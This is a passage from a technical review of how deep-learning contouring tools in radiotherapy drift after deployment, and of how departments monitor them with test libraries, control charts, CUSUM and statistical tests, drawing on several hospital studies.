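A model can fail on a new kind of scan because the brightness, sharpness or anatomy differs from its training data. Intravenous contrast agent, for example, passes through the kidneys into the bladder and can make the urine much brighter on CT. A model trained on scans without contrast may leave out the bright part, which the reviewer then has to add. Thicker slices blur the top and bottom of an organ, and each slice the model misses removes more of the organ's length from the contour.

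Rectal spacers change a patient's anatomy. *Comparison of Vendor-Pretrained and Custom-Trained Deep Learning Segmentation Models* comes from a hospital that made spacers standard after some of the study's patients had been treated. When a spacer was present, the vendor's model performed significantly worse than one trained on the hospital's own data. A department that commissioned such a product before adopting spacers could have good test results that no longer apply to most of its prostate patients. In *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model*, spacers still reduced accuracy after a 2025 software upgrade.

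The mix of patients can also change without any new equipment or technique. In the Yamanashi tests, the heart contour failed only in atypical patients. At the failure rate found in those patients, if their share of a department's chest patients rose from 10% to 20%, the expected overall failure rate would double from 2.7% to 5.3%, even though the model performed as before on each type of patient.

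An AI tool's performance can change suddenly when its inputs change. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening case in which a routine software upgrade to the mammography system altered the contrast and processing of the images, tripling an AI tool's recall rate, the share of women it flagged for further tests. Recalibrating the tool's decision threshold for the new software brought the recall rate back to an acceptable level while keeping sensitivity high.

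Other screening studies found similar results. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested one commercial tool on 22,673 examinations from three devices in Switzerland and found that its performance differed considerably between devices. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography system on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. These cases differed enough from the earlier test set that the system's threshold needed recalibration.

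A similar problem in radiotherapy contouring can be harder to notice and fix. A tripled recall rate in mammography is hard to miss because every extra flag creates work, but a department may not notice a gradual increase in contour editing unless it keeps records. A mammography tool also produces a score, so changing one threshold can correct much of the problem. A department usually can't fix a contouring model this way, so it has to edit more, exclude the affected scans or ask the vendor for a better model.

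### A new standard or different habits

A revised contouring guideline can make a previously acceptable contour wrong. Suppose the lung cancer department in the earlier example adopted a heart definition that included the pulmonary artery for all its patients. Reviewers would have to add the artery every time, and their edits would make it look as if the model had suddenly deteriorated. It would be more serious if a reviewer forgot the new rule, because the contour would still look acceptable but the reported heart dose would no longer be based on the protocol's definition of the heart.

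The clinical contours used to judge a model can also become more like the model's own. *Deep-learning system to improve the quality and efficiency of volumetric heart segmentation* compared automatic heart contours with those clinicians had used for 5,677 patients with breast cancer. Between scans from 2008 and scans from 2018, the median Dice rose from 0.85 to 0.91, and the share of patients with a Dice below 0.85 fell from 46.7% to 5.6%. The system was the same throughout, so the clinical contours, the scans or the patients must have changed. If clinical practice had moved away from the model's contours, the same system would have appeared to get worse.

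Users can change the results even when the written standard stays the same. The Imperial College audit showed that staff may edit less because they follow guidelines more closely, ignore harmless errors or trust the tool too much. The approved contours can also shift as soon as a tool goes live. In *Comprehensive clinical evaluation of deep learning-based auto-segmentation for radiotherapy*, liver and kidney contours tended to match the original manual ones less closely when oncologists started from automatic contours. The researchers suggest that some participants considered the automatic contours acceptable and left them unchanged. The sample was too small for statistical tests.

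Routine use can also differ from the conditions of a pilot study. *Comparison of the use of a clinically implemented deep learning segmentation model* reports on a hospital's use of a breast cancer tool it had trained itself. The tool saved about as much time on organs at risk as it had in the pilot. For patients whose targets included lymph node levels 1–4, staff spent significantly longer on the target volumes than in the pilot, although they still took 33% less time than with manual contouring. Different patients or reviewers could explain the longer times, so they aren't evidence that the model had deteriorated.

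### How an update can improve one organ and worsen another

A software update can change a contour if the vendor retrains the network or changes the steps that follow it, such as smoothing or removing overlaps between organs. A new software library or graphics processor can also round numbers slightly differently, which may move voxels across the cut-off between inside and outside an organ. These differences are usually tiny, but an installation error or an incompatible component could have a larger effect. Local settings also affect the contour. For example, staff at Imperial added 1 mm to the spinal cord contour.

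Tomita, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Proposal for a Method for Assessing the Quality*, examined updates to a commercial product, Siemens's AI-Rad Companion Organs RT, at St Luke's International Hospital in Tokyo. Using scans of 109 patients, they first compared the contours of 28 organs across three versions of the software, with strict limits for detecting changes. Nine organs exceeded at least one limit. They then compared the contours of those organs with ones drawn by radiation oncologists.

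The brain and bladder contours improved on average. The rectum, which they tested in 25 patients, had a mixed result:

| Rectum contour, mean (range) | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.85 (0.74–0.92) | 0.85 (0.68–0.94) |
| Average distance between surfaces | 1.5 mm (0.7–2.3) | 1.4 mm (0.4–3.3) |
| Maximum Hausdorff distance | 7.6 mm (4.0–11.6) | 11.3 mm (2.4–56.8) |

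The Hausdorff distances were 0.76 cm and 1.13 cm, with worst cases of 1.16 cm and 5.68 cm. The paper labels these values as millimetres in one passage but uses centimetres in its test limits and discussion, and centimetres fit better with the scans' 2 mm slice thickness.

On every measure, the best contours became better after the update and the worst became worse. In one patient, the new version drew a separate patch well away from the rectum. Without that patient, the mean Hausdorff distance after the update would have been about 9.4 mm, so this single failure accounts for roughly half of the increase. The new version also ended the rectum contour too early in 9 of the 25 patients. The increase in mean Hausdorff distance was barely significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers made dozens of comparisons, so chance could explain it, but the stray patch and the shortened contours were visible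 on the scans.

The vendor's documentation did not disclose that the rectum contour had worsened. Tomita and colleagues did not measure whether this change affected dose. They also assessed the rectum only from 1 cm above the prostate to 1 cm below it, which left out errors further away.

Some of the apparent improvement in the brain contour came from leaving out the brainstem, which the old version had included. The rest of the contour stayed the same. The new version fits the hospital's definition better, but a department can't directly compare mean brain doses from before and after the update. The change in definition alone could also make a plan meet or miss a brain dose limit.

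The upgrade at the MD Anderson Cancer Center produced mostly stable or slightly better results. Average Dice rose from 0.87 to 0.89 for the jawbone and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the oesophagus in chest patients. Contours of the right lung improved slightly, while those of the left lung became slightly worse. According to *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model*, the vendor had updated the models for eight existing structures, but the jawbone, oesophagus and lungs were not among them. The new version also merged the separate models into one, which may explain the changes, though some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. A list of updated organs is a poor guide to which contours will change. The misplaced spinal canal described earlier also appeared only after this upgrade.

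Retraining a model can improve its accuracy for some patients but reduce it for others it used to handle well, because the network uses many of the same weights for different tasks. Guan and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting and warn that it can affect rare conditions and particular groups of patients. Vendors seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to tell whether forgetting caused a specific failure.

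In another case from the Royal College of Radiologists, an update to a tool that measures lung nodules had a much larger effect. When staff compared the two versions on the same scans, the number of nodules detected differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured size differed enough to change decisions about follow-up. Updates can also help, as blinded ratings of the second rectal cancer model in Beijing showed.

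### A prostate model over ten years

Slow changes are harder to study because researchers need years of comparable data. *Performance Deterioration of Deep Learning Models after Clinical Deployment* (2022) covers 1,328 prostate cancer patients who had radiotherapy at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas between January 2006 and August 2022. The researchers trained a model on patients from 2006 to 2011 and tested it on patients from 2012 to 2022, as if the hospital had introduced it in 2012 and never updated it. They compared the model's contours with the clinical contours using Dice scores and plotted a moving average that gave more weight to recent patients.

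The model performed best from 2012 to 2014. After 2015, its agreement with the clinical contours fell notably for the prostate and rectum but remained stable for the bladder. The researchers then used multiple linear regression, which estimates the separate contribution of several factors, to look for explanations:

| Organ | Factors associated with contour quality |
|---|---|
| Prostate | Physicians' contouring styles, spacers, slice thickness, use of MRI to guide contouring, contrast agent |
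| Rectum | Slice thickness, physicians' contouring styles, spacers |
| Bladder | Mainly contrast agent |

Three of the four sources of change appear to have contributed to the decline. The fourth, the software, stayed the same. Spacers, slice thickness and contrast changed the inputs. Contouring with MRI may have changed where clinicians placed the edge of the prostate, and individual physicians differed in style. Regression can't prove that any of these factors caused the decline, especially if the hospital introduced several of them around the same time.

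In an earlier analysis by the same group, *An Initial Longitudinal Performance Analysis for a Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Segmentation*, Wang, Dohopolski and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 120 patients, tuned it on 29 and tested it on 758 from 2012 to 2021. The highest and lowest points of the moving average differed by 0.063 for the prostate, 0.056 for the femoral heads, 0.032 for the rectum and 0.010 for the bladder. These gaps probably overstate the lasting decline, because the averages also rose and fell considerably during the period.

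For a spherical prostate with a radius of 22 mm, a fall in Dice from 0.85 to 0.79 is equivalent to about 1 mm of extra error in every direction. But these are averages, and the fall could be larger in a minority of patients. If a third of patients had spacers and the whole decline occurred in that group, their average Dice would have fallen by about 0.19.

The Dallas results come from an older type of practice and a model trained at one hospital on scans that were up to 16 years old by the end of the test. They show that a model can get worse when nobody updates it, but they don't provide a rate of decline for current commercial products.

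### A commercial tool over one year

*Longitudinal Performance Assessment of an AI-Based Auto-Segmentation Tool Using Statistical Process Control*, presented at the 2025 meeting of the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO), found much less change. Hobbis, Chen and colleagues studied a commercial product at WashU Medicine in St. Louis. They collected 215 sets of chest and pelvic contours from three months spaced six months apart, starting just after go-live. The data included 2,475 automatic contours of 24 organs.

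| | First month | Six months later | Twelve months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Mean Hausdorff distance | 11.4 mm | 9.2 mm | 9.4 mm |

Dice differed significantly between months for four organs, and Hausdorff distance differed significantly for two. With 24 organs, chance would produce about one significant difference per measure for each pair of months compared. Slice thickness had a clearer effect in the chest, where Dice differed between 2 mm and 3 mm slices for six organs. In the pelvis, Dice differed between 1.5 mm and 3 mm slices for only one organ. A change in scan protocol could therefore affect results in one part of the body much more than in another.

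Hobbis and colleagues also used the first month's results to set limits for each organ. In later months, six organs had more cases outside their limits than expected. The researchers reviewed individual cases and found metal artefacts, disease and abnormal anatomy. These cases were difficult for the tool, but they aren't evidence that it had become worse at outlining ordinary ones.

### Why the two studies disagree

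The length of follow-up may explain much of the difference. In Dallas, the decline came at least three years after the simulated go-live, so a one-year study there would probably also have found good, stable performance. St. Louis may not have introduced a major new technique during its one year of data.

The models also differed. The Dallas model was trained on one hospital's patients, whereas a commercial product may have more varied training data, which would make it less sensitive to local changes, but the abstract by Hobbis and colleagues does not identify the product or its training data. Their averages also cover many organs, most of which may be easier to outline than the prostate. A decline in one or two organs would barely affect an average across 24.

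The two teams also used different reference contours. The Dallas researchers compared their model's output with contours from patients treated without that model, so its output could not have influenced the clinicians. The St. Louis team used the contours that physicians approved after seeing the automatic ones. Anchoring can hide drift in this second kind of comparison. Suppose reviewers remove 30% of each error, as they did on average in the Essen experiment. If the automatic contour's error grew from 2 mm to 5 mm, the edit would grow only from 0.6 mm to 1.5 mm. If reviewers also became less attentive, the edits might not grow at all.

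The St. Louis result is therefore good evidence that staff did not have to edit much more after a year. It is weaker evidence that the automatic contours stayed as accurate, and it provides little information about rare failures. If the 215 sets were spread evenly, each month had about 36 patients for each part of the body. An increase in serious failures from 3% to 6% would then mean one extra case per month, too few to distinguish from chance.

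### How common is drift?

Few hospitals have published measurements of drift in radiotherapy, and the results vary. Agreement declined in Dallas, stayed stable in St. Louis and showed no trend over six months in Milan. At Imperial, it rose for several reasons at once. Monitoring in Eindhoven also detected a shift in humerus contours. These studies used different models, organs and reference contours, so combining their results would not give a meaningful rate. Hospitals that monitor their tools closely enough to publish the results may also differ from other hospitals.

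The evidence is stronger for changes that follow a specific event, such as a software update or the introduction of spacers. Researchers can run two software versions on the same scans, so differences in patients and reviewers don't affect the comparison. But the Tokyo and MD Anderson studies each covered one product at one hospital, with about 20 to 30 patients for each part of the body.

Guan and colleagues associate data shifts mainly with gradual decline, and individual abnormal inputs with sudden failure. In a radiotherapy department, a shift can also be abrupt, because a scanner upgrade may alter every image taken afterwards. Several abrupt shifts over ten years could look like a gradual decline when researchers plot a moving average. The Dallas results may partly reflect this, since new spacers and scan settings don't reach every patient on the same day.

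None of these studies followed a current commercial tool for several years and compared it with contours that clinicians drew independently. The long-term studies in Dallas and St. Louis also did not measure whether drift changed the dose to patients.

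## Detecting change with test libraries and control charts

To detect a change in performance, a department needs earlier results for comparison and a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to ignore. It can get these results by rerunning the software on a fixed set of scans or by tracking how much staff edit the software's contours. The two methods detect different kinds of change, so a department needs both.

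### What to monitor

The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 guidance on monitoring starts with an inventory. Since 1 October 2024, UK radiation regulations have required healthcare providers to keep a register of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. The register must list the company, the brand name, the current version, and the years in which the department installed the original product and the current version. The college suggests adding other AI devices to the register.

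Exact dates are worth recording for software updates and for changes to scanners, scan protocols, contouring guidelines and local settings. The year alone is too vague for monitoring, because if editing rises in March, staff need to know whether an update arrived in February or April.

The college divides monitoring into people, process and product. In the lung cancer example, "people" covers whether staff use the tool only on patients within its scope and review the contours properly. "Process" covers whether every planning scan reaches the tool and the contours return promptly. The vendor's reports on processing times and failure rates can help departments check this. "Product" covers the accuracy of the contours. The college asks each department to name one person who is responsible for monitoring and reports regularly to the clinical director. It leaves local governance meetings to decide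 how often to audit, how many cases to include and what thresholds for action to set.

### Rerunning a fixed set of scans

A test library is a fixed set of local scans with known results. In its guidance on auto-contouring, the Royal College of Radiologists recommends rerunning the tool on such a library at least once a year and after any change in the imaging system. It advises automating the shape measures if possible and says clinicians may also briefly rate the contours.

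The commissioning cases are a good starting point, because the department already has reference contours for them. Staff save the tool's original contours. After each rerun, they compare the new contours with the saved ones to see whether the software's behaviour has changed, and with the reference contours to see whether any change is an improvement. If the version and settings are the same as before, the new and saved contours should be almost identical, so the tolerance can be much tighter than the one for clinical acceptability.

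Because the scans stay the same, a small library can reveal slight changes in the tool's output that affect most patients. Rare failures, such as the stray patch far from the rectum after the Tokyo update, are still easy to miss, so the library should include difficult anatomy and any cases the tool has failed on before. The college advises adding cases gradually. Staff should report the added cases separately from the original set, because new patients could change the average even if the tool hasn't changed. Many vendors charge per case, so a department may want to agree the cost of reruns in its contract.

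A rerun cannot show the effect of a new scanner if every scan in the library came from the old one, because the software receives the same images as before and produces the same contours. Staff therefore have to add scans made with any new imaging equipment or protocol, and scans of any new kind of patient the department starts to treat.

### Tracking edits in current patients

Override records cover current patients, scanners and software. Arjmandi and colleagues recommend both testing on benchmark data and tracking how often staff correct contours. They note that a change in corrections may come from the model or from its users.

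At Imperial College Healthcare, Mason and colleagues found that staff edited contours of the brachial plexus, a network of nerves near the shoulder, less over time. They attribute this to the department starting to contour the plexus for breast and lung treatments with less strict tolerances, rather than only for stereotactic treatment. Editing of the main airways also fell, which could reflect automation bias. But the audit included only 27 airway contours in 18 months, about three in each two-month period, so the fall could also be due to chance.

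The two signals have different blind spots:

| Change | Test library | Edits in current patients |
|---|---|---|
| Software update worsens a contour | Visible if the library includes the affected organ and anatomy | Visible if reviewers correct the error |
| New scanner or kind of patient | Invisible until staff add suitable scans | Visible if reviewers correct the errors |
| New contouring definition | Invisible until staff update the reference contours | Visible as more editing |
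| Less careful review | Invisible | Looks like better performance |
| Error that every reviewer misses | Visible if the reference contours are independent | Invisible |

Neither signal reveals an error that occurs only on a new scanner and that reviewers don't notice. Detecting such an error requires independent contours of recent patients, such as the blinded samples described earlier.

### Building a control chart

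A control chart plots a measurement in date order, with limits that mark unusual values. Suppose the lung cancer department wants to use added path length to monitor edits to the heart contour.

1. Staff choose a baseline period in which the software, scanners and protocol stayed the same, and check a sample of its contours independently. They use 30 consecutive patients.
2. They draw the centre line at the baseline mean, which is 40 cm.
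3. They calculate the standard deviation, 10 cm, and draw limits three standard deviations either side of the mean, at 10 cm and 70 cm.
4. They plot each new patient without recalculating the limits, because limits that follow the data would hide a gradual change.

If the values follow a normal distribution, about 1 in 370 will fall outside these limits by chance. Limits of two standard deviations, at 20 cm and 60 cm, detect smaller changes, but about 1 in 22 values will fall outside them by chance.

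A small baseline makes the limits unreliable. The estimated standard deviation has a typical error of about 24% with 10 patients, 13% with 30 and 4% with 300. A gradual shift during the baseline period would also inflate the standard deviation. To reduce this problem, statisticians often estimate the standard deviation from the average absolute difference between neighbouring values, divided by 1.128.

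Editing data are often not normally distributed. In Eindhoven, staff left 35 of 44 left kidney contours unedited, so the median added path length was zero, but the longest was 2,066 voxels. Limits based on the mean and standard deviation make little sense for such data, because the lower limit could be negative and a path length cannot. A department can instead use the median as the centre line and percentiles as the limits. The 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles enclose the same share of the data as two standard deviations either side of the mean do in a normal distribution. About one patient in 43 lies beyond each limit, so with 30 baseline patients the position of a limit depends on the one or two most extreme cases.

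Control limits describe what is usual, which may not be acceptable. If a tool drew the oesophagus contour too short in every patient from the first day, its chart would look stable. The department therefore also needs tolerances based on clinical importance.

### Nelson rules and false alarms

A lasting change can be too small to push any single value outside the limits. In 1984 the statistician Lloyd Nelson published eight rules for spotting unusual patterns on a control chart. The first three detect outliers, shifts and steady drifts:

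| Rule | Pattern | Chance in a given set of independent points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One point more than three standard deviations from the mean | 1 in 370 |
| 2 | Nine consecutive points on the same side of the centre line | 1 in 256 |
| 3 | Six consecutive points that all rise or all fall | 1 in 360 |

The figure for rule 2 assumes that the centre line is the median, so each point has an even chance of falling on either side. The chance that nine given points all lie above it is (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, so the chance that they all lie on the same side, above or below, is 1 in 256. For rule 3, six different values can occur in 720 orders, of which one rises throughout and one falls throughout.

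These chances are small for one chart, but a department may have many. Thirty organs with four measures each need 120 charts. If the charts were independent and staff looked at nine points on each, the chance of at least one false shift would be

1 − (255/256)¹²⁰ = 37%

False alarms accumulate as patients arrive. On a stable chart, a new run of nine begins about once in every 512 points. With 200 contours of each organ a year, the 120 charts would receive 24,000 points and produce about 47 false shifts, almost one a week. Rule 1 would add about 65 false outliers, or about 1,100 if its limits were set at two standard deviations. The four measures of a contour tend to change together, so the alarms would cluster, but the average total would be the same.

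Real editing data also violate the assumptions behind control charts. When most kidney contours need no editing, the median Dice is 1 and no contour can score above it. Results from consecutive patients aren't independent either. If a dosimetrist who edits heavily covers for a colleague for two weeks, nine high editing values in a row are quite likely even though the tool has not changed. To limit false alarms, a department can chart fewer organs and measures, or require several measures to show a change before it investigates.

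### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small lasting changes by adding up deviations from the baseline. Staff first convert each value x into a standardised value, z:

z = (x − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation

They then update two running totals, one for increases and one for decreases. In the form given by the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, these are

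C⁺ = max(0, previous C⁺ + z − k)

C⁻ = max(0, previous C⁻ − z − k)

Both totals start at zero. The allowance, k, stops ordinary variation from building up. By default, the statistics program JMP sets k to half the shift the user wants to detect. The chart signals a change when either total exceeds a chosen limit, h.

To detect an increase of one standard deviation in edits to the heart, the lung cancer department sets k at 0.5 and h at 4. After a software update, the next seven patients give these results:

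| Patient | Added path length | z | C⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 cm | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 55 cm | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 38 cm | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 52 cm | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 59 cm | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 48 cm | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 56 cm | 1.6 | 4.1 |

The total passes 4 at the seventh patient. All the values are within even the narrower limits of 20 cm and 60 cm. Rule 2 could not signal before the twelfth patient, because the third value falls below the centre line and interrupts the run.

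For normally distributed data, the average number of patients before an alarm is:

| Method | No change | Increase of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One point beyond three standard deviations | 370 | 44 |
| Nine points on the same side | 511 | 24 |
| CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 | 465 | 10 |

CUSUM detects a change of this size much faster than the simple limits do, with a similar rate of false alarms. Lowering h to 4 would cut the average delay to about eight patients but make false alarms almost three times as common. The simple limits are still useful for detecting single gross errors, which CUSUM can take longer to signal.

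Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, tested CUSUM on breast imaging data. When performance changed abruptly by 1.5 standard deviations, the chart detected the change in an average of 5 days, with 293 days between false alarms. It also worked without confirmed diagnoses, by tracking the share of examinations that the AI tool classified as negative. When tuned to detect small shifts, it could handle data that were not normally distributed. With an average of 40 examinations a day, they expected almost no false alarms in 60 days. The Eindhoven hospital collected only about 21 patients' contours a week, across all parts of the body, so a radiotherapy department should expect to wait much longer to detect a change.

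A change in the mix of patients can also set off a CUSUM alarm. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes risk-adjusted CUSUM charts of how often clinicians disagree with AI systems that grade the output of other AI tools. A risk-adjusted chart compares each result with what staff would expect for that patient. For contouring, the expected amount of editing could depend on the scan protocol, the tumour's position and whether the patient has had surgery. But if staff also adjusted for which scanner was used, the chart would not show a problem caused by a new scanner.

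### The Eindhoven study

Van Acht and colleagues describe their study at the Catharina Hospital as the first to apply control charts with Nelson rules to automatic contours in radiotherapy. Logging began on 28 August 2024. In six months, the planning software saved 545 pairs of automatic and approved structure files, with 3,093 contours of organs and targets.

For each pair of contours, a script calculated Dice, surface Dice with a 3 mm tolerance, HD95 and added path length. The researchers based the centre lines and limits on these clinical data because staff had edited less in routine use than at commissioning, although the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers think staff probably took more care during the commissioning test, though automation bias could also have contributed.

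They began with limits of three standard deviations but chose two to make the charts more sensitive. For data that were not normally distributed, they used the median and the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles. They also adapted the rules:

| Purpose | Adapted rule | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | At least three of the four measures outside their limits | 93 |
| Shift | Nine consecutive values of any measure on one side of the centre line, with a tolerance of 0.5% | 16 |
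| Drift | Six consecutive values of any measure rising or falling | 1 |

Staff had changed 88 of the 93 outliers more than usual and 5 less than usual. Investigating all of them meant examining three to four contours a week. The researchers attribute 12 to human error, and later described these in ESTRO's 2026 abstract book as labelling errors. Labelling errors would fit the data, since several structures had a lowest Dice of 0 and a contour saved under the wrong name may not overlap the original at all.

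The humerus (upper arm bone) accounted for 4 of the 16 shifts. All four came after the hospital upgraded its planning software in week 15, and the moving average went outside the control limits. The heart had fewer outliers after the upgrade, apparently because of it, but its average did not shift. The other 12 shifts were temporary and stayed within the limits. The only drift was a run of seven increases in added path length for the brainstem, which had no lasting effect.

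Monitoring current patients revealed the humerus problem, which van Acht and colleagues attribute in the conference summary to the combination of the new contouring model and a new CT scanner. The problem was unexpected because the model had passed commissioning. If the commissioning test cases came only from the old scanner, neither they nor a test library of the same scans could have revealed it.

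However, staff noticed the decline in their daily work at about the same time as the charts signalled it. This supports the alarm but does not show that the charts were faster than an attentive user. The hospital collected 67 humerus contours in six months, so nine consecutive cases would normally take more than three weeks to collect.

The number of outliers is also hard to interpret. The researchers compare their rate of 3.0% with the 4.6% expected beyond two standard deviations in normal data. But they calculated the limits from the same data they were monitoring, so some contours had to fall outside them however well the tool performed. With only 11 contours, for example, the usual percentile calculation puts the lowest value outside the limit unless it is tied. If the baseline included contours made after the upgrade, the poor humerus results would also have widened the limits and moved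 the centre line towards those results.

Chance could account for the 12 temporary shifts. If all 3,093 contours were independent and equally likely to fall above or below their medians, runs of nine on the same side would occur about six times for each measure, or more than 20 times across the four. The tolerance and the many unedited contours would reduce this number, but 12 false alarms would still be unsurprising.

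Many structures had few cases. The researchers calculated limits only for structures with more than ten contours, which excluded the bladder, rectum and both femoral heads. According to a review they cite, charts of individual values need about 300 cases for reliable limits, although most radiotherapy studies use 30. Only the heart and the two lungs had more than 300. The charts also combined tumour sites, and staff may edit the same organ for different reasons depending on the tumour site.

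Van Acht and colleagues did not measure sensitivity or specificity, so nobody knows how many important changes the system would miss. Researchers could test this by adding artificial errors of known size to past records and counting how many the charts detect. The study shows that a hospital can collect the data automatically, without extra work for clinicians, and that the charts can detect at least one real problem. The team has published the code, which needs only Python and standard structure files. The lead author received a research grant from the maker of the planning software.

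### Monitoring dose as well as shape

The Eindhoven charts show how much a contour changed but not whether the change mattered to the patient. In *A geometry and dose-volume based performance monitoring of artificial intelligence models*, De Kerf, Claessens and colleagues (2023) added dose to the comparison. They studied 50 prostate cancer patients in Antwerp who had stereotactic treatment in five sessions of 7.25 Gy.

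Surface Dice for the bladder and the anorectum (the rectum and anal canal) was calculated twice, once over the whole organ, as is standard, and once over only the slices within 2 cm of the target. For the anorectum, the average was 0.98 for the whole organ and 0.93 near the target, so the standard score understated the editing near the target, where it mattered most. For the bladder, the averages were 0.98 and 0.97.

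They then placed the automatic and corrected contours on the approved plan and calculated the absolute difference in dose. Combining this with local surface Dice gave four groups:

| | Dose difference below 1 Gy | Dose difference above 1 Gy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual local surface Dice | Little reason for concern | Small edit that matters |
| Unusually low local surface Dice | Large edit with little effect | Large edit that matters |

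"Unusually low" meant more than one standard deviation below the average. Contours with small edits but large dose differences are the most useful for monitoring, because a chart of shape alone would miss them. The choice of dose measure affects which contours fall into this group. The dose to the hottest 0.03 cm³ often barely changed when a contour moved within an area of uniform dose, while the mean dose averaged over too much tissue to show local changes. De Kerf and colleagues therefore recommend the dose to the hottest 1 cm³ or more.

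The 1 Gy limit is a tolerance, not a control limit, and it can be too generous or too strict for a particular patient. If the dose constraint is 36 Gy, an edit that changes the dose from 20 Gy to 21 Gy may be harmless, but one that changes it from 35.8 Gy to 36.2 Gy would exceed the constraint. A department could therefore also count edits that change whether a plan meets a constraint.

The team monitored the planning model separately by comparing its unedited plans with the approved ones. The unedited plans met all mandatory dose goals in 90% of patients and all the stricter optimal goals in 32%. The approved plans, which planners had refined where necessary, met them in 100% and 74%. The approved plans were sometimes scaled differently, which may affect the comparison.

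De Kerf and colleagues also compared the patients' anatomy with the model's training data, which came from Toronto. The average bladder volume was 226 cm³ in Antwerp and 141 cm³ in Toronto, perhaps because the hospitals prepared patients differently. When the automatic plan missed an optimal goal that the planner could meet, the organ was usually larger than was typical in the training data. In other cases, the target and organ overlapped so much that even the planner could not meet the goal. A department that records organ volumes and overlaps can therefore tell whether a missed goal is due to a weakness in the model or to the patient's anatomy, and notice when its patients no longer resemble those in the training data.

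This was early work on one treatment at one centre. The team did not track the measures over time or set control limits for them. They also could not monitor the prostate contour, because clinicians used MRI and sometimes included the seminal vesicles, while the model outlined only the prostate on CT.

The programme at Aarhus University Hospital is closer to routine surveillance. Holm and colleagues have archived automatic and approved contours for all 288 head and neck patients since January 2024. Their fixed thresholds are a surface Dice at 2 mm above 0.9 for critical organs and 0.8 for others, and a mean surface distance below 2 mm. After a year, they used the monitoring results and users' comments to make small changes to the steps that tidy the contours. They then added the dose comparison described earlier. Without it, staff might have spent much of their time investigating differences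 in the shape of the thin swallowing muscles, even though these differences had little average effect on dose.

### The case for formal statistical tests

Control charts use rules of thumb whose error rates are often unknown for real clinical data. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for formal hypothesis tests with known error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release, and describe current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive.

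They propose testing separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has become worse. For performance, the hospital chooses the largest loss it would accept, τ, and tests two hypotheses:

H₀: earlier performance − current performance ≤ τ

H₁: earlier performance − current performance > τ

Setting τ in advance prevents a trivial change from triggering an alarm just because the sample is large. It also makes clinicians decide what loss would matter before they see the results.

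A formal statistical test can show when a striking difference is only weak evidence of a real change. In a Royal College of Radiologists example, disagreement between clinicians and a tool for detecting collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% between audits, which prompts a review. If each audit covered 100 cases, the rise from three disagreements to eight could easily be chance. With 500 cases in each audit, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Even with the smaller audits, a department may still want to review the eight disagreements, since this takes little effort and one could be a serious error.

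Repeated testing, like having many charts, increases the number of false alarms. A department that tests 120 measures at the usual 5% level should expect six false alarms if nothing has changed. Testing again every month adds more. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, and to methods that remain valid however often staff look at the data. These methods require stronger evidence for each alarm, so real changes may take longer to detect.

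The main obstacle is the lack of known correct answers, which the researchers acknowledge. A radiotherapy department has thousands of approved contours but few independent ones. A test based on edits can mislead if reviewers have become less careful, even if it controls its error rate. Formal tests are therefore most useful for test libraries and samples of independent contours.

### Small departments

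A department that contours a particular organ twice a month needs 15 months to collect a baseline of 30 patients. The CUSUM chart in the table above would then take five months on average to signal a change of one standard deviation. Formal tests also need many patients. An 80% chance of detecting an average change of half a standard deviation requires about 63 patients before the change and 63 after. Detecting a rise in serious failures from 3% to 6% takes about 750 patients in each period. Even at Eindhoven's rate of 67 humerus contours in six months, collecting 750 would take more than five years.

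The college says that hospitals without the infrastructure for automated monitoring can get equivalent assurance on a smaller scale from targeted manual review. This is plausible for frequent problems but not for rare ones.

Small departments should rely more on test libraries, which don't depend on patient numbers. They can limit control charts to a few organs where errors are likely and dangerous. They can also average the standardised results for all organs in each patient and plot the averages on one chart. This gives the chart more data and helps detect changes that affect many organs, such as a new scan setting, but it may hide a fault in a single organ. After any known change, staff can compare the AI contours for the next ten or so patients with independent contours, without waiting for a chart to signal.

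Hospitals with the same software can also pool their results. If five departments each contour the organ for two patients a month, together they reach ten patients in a month. The college keeps a registry that UK departments can use to find others with the same tool, and van Acht and colleagues propose extending their system to several hospitals. Each hospital still needs its own chart, because a shift of one standard deviation at one of five equally busy sites would move the pooled average by only a fifth of a standard deviation.

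*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a feasibility study of shared monitoring for chest X-ray tools. The study used CUSUM charts to track how often each tool reported a finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex. This measure did not require confirmed diagnoses. The platform kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second site's data after that period had passed, so they could report these results only for the first site. A radiotherapy department needs to keep its records much longer, since slow changes may take years to appear and staff may later want to repeat the analysis with a better measure.

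## Acting on alarms, incidents and software updates

An alarm on a control chart shows that something has changed but not why. The person responsible for monitoring has to find the cause, decide whether staff can keep using the tool in the meantime, and check whether the change has affected patients who already have a plan. If the error could cause serious harm and reviewers could miss it, as with a gap in the spinal cord contour, they need a warning the same day, even if the cause is still unknown.

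### Finding the cause

It makes sense to start with the quickest checks:

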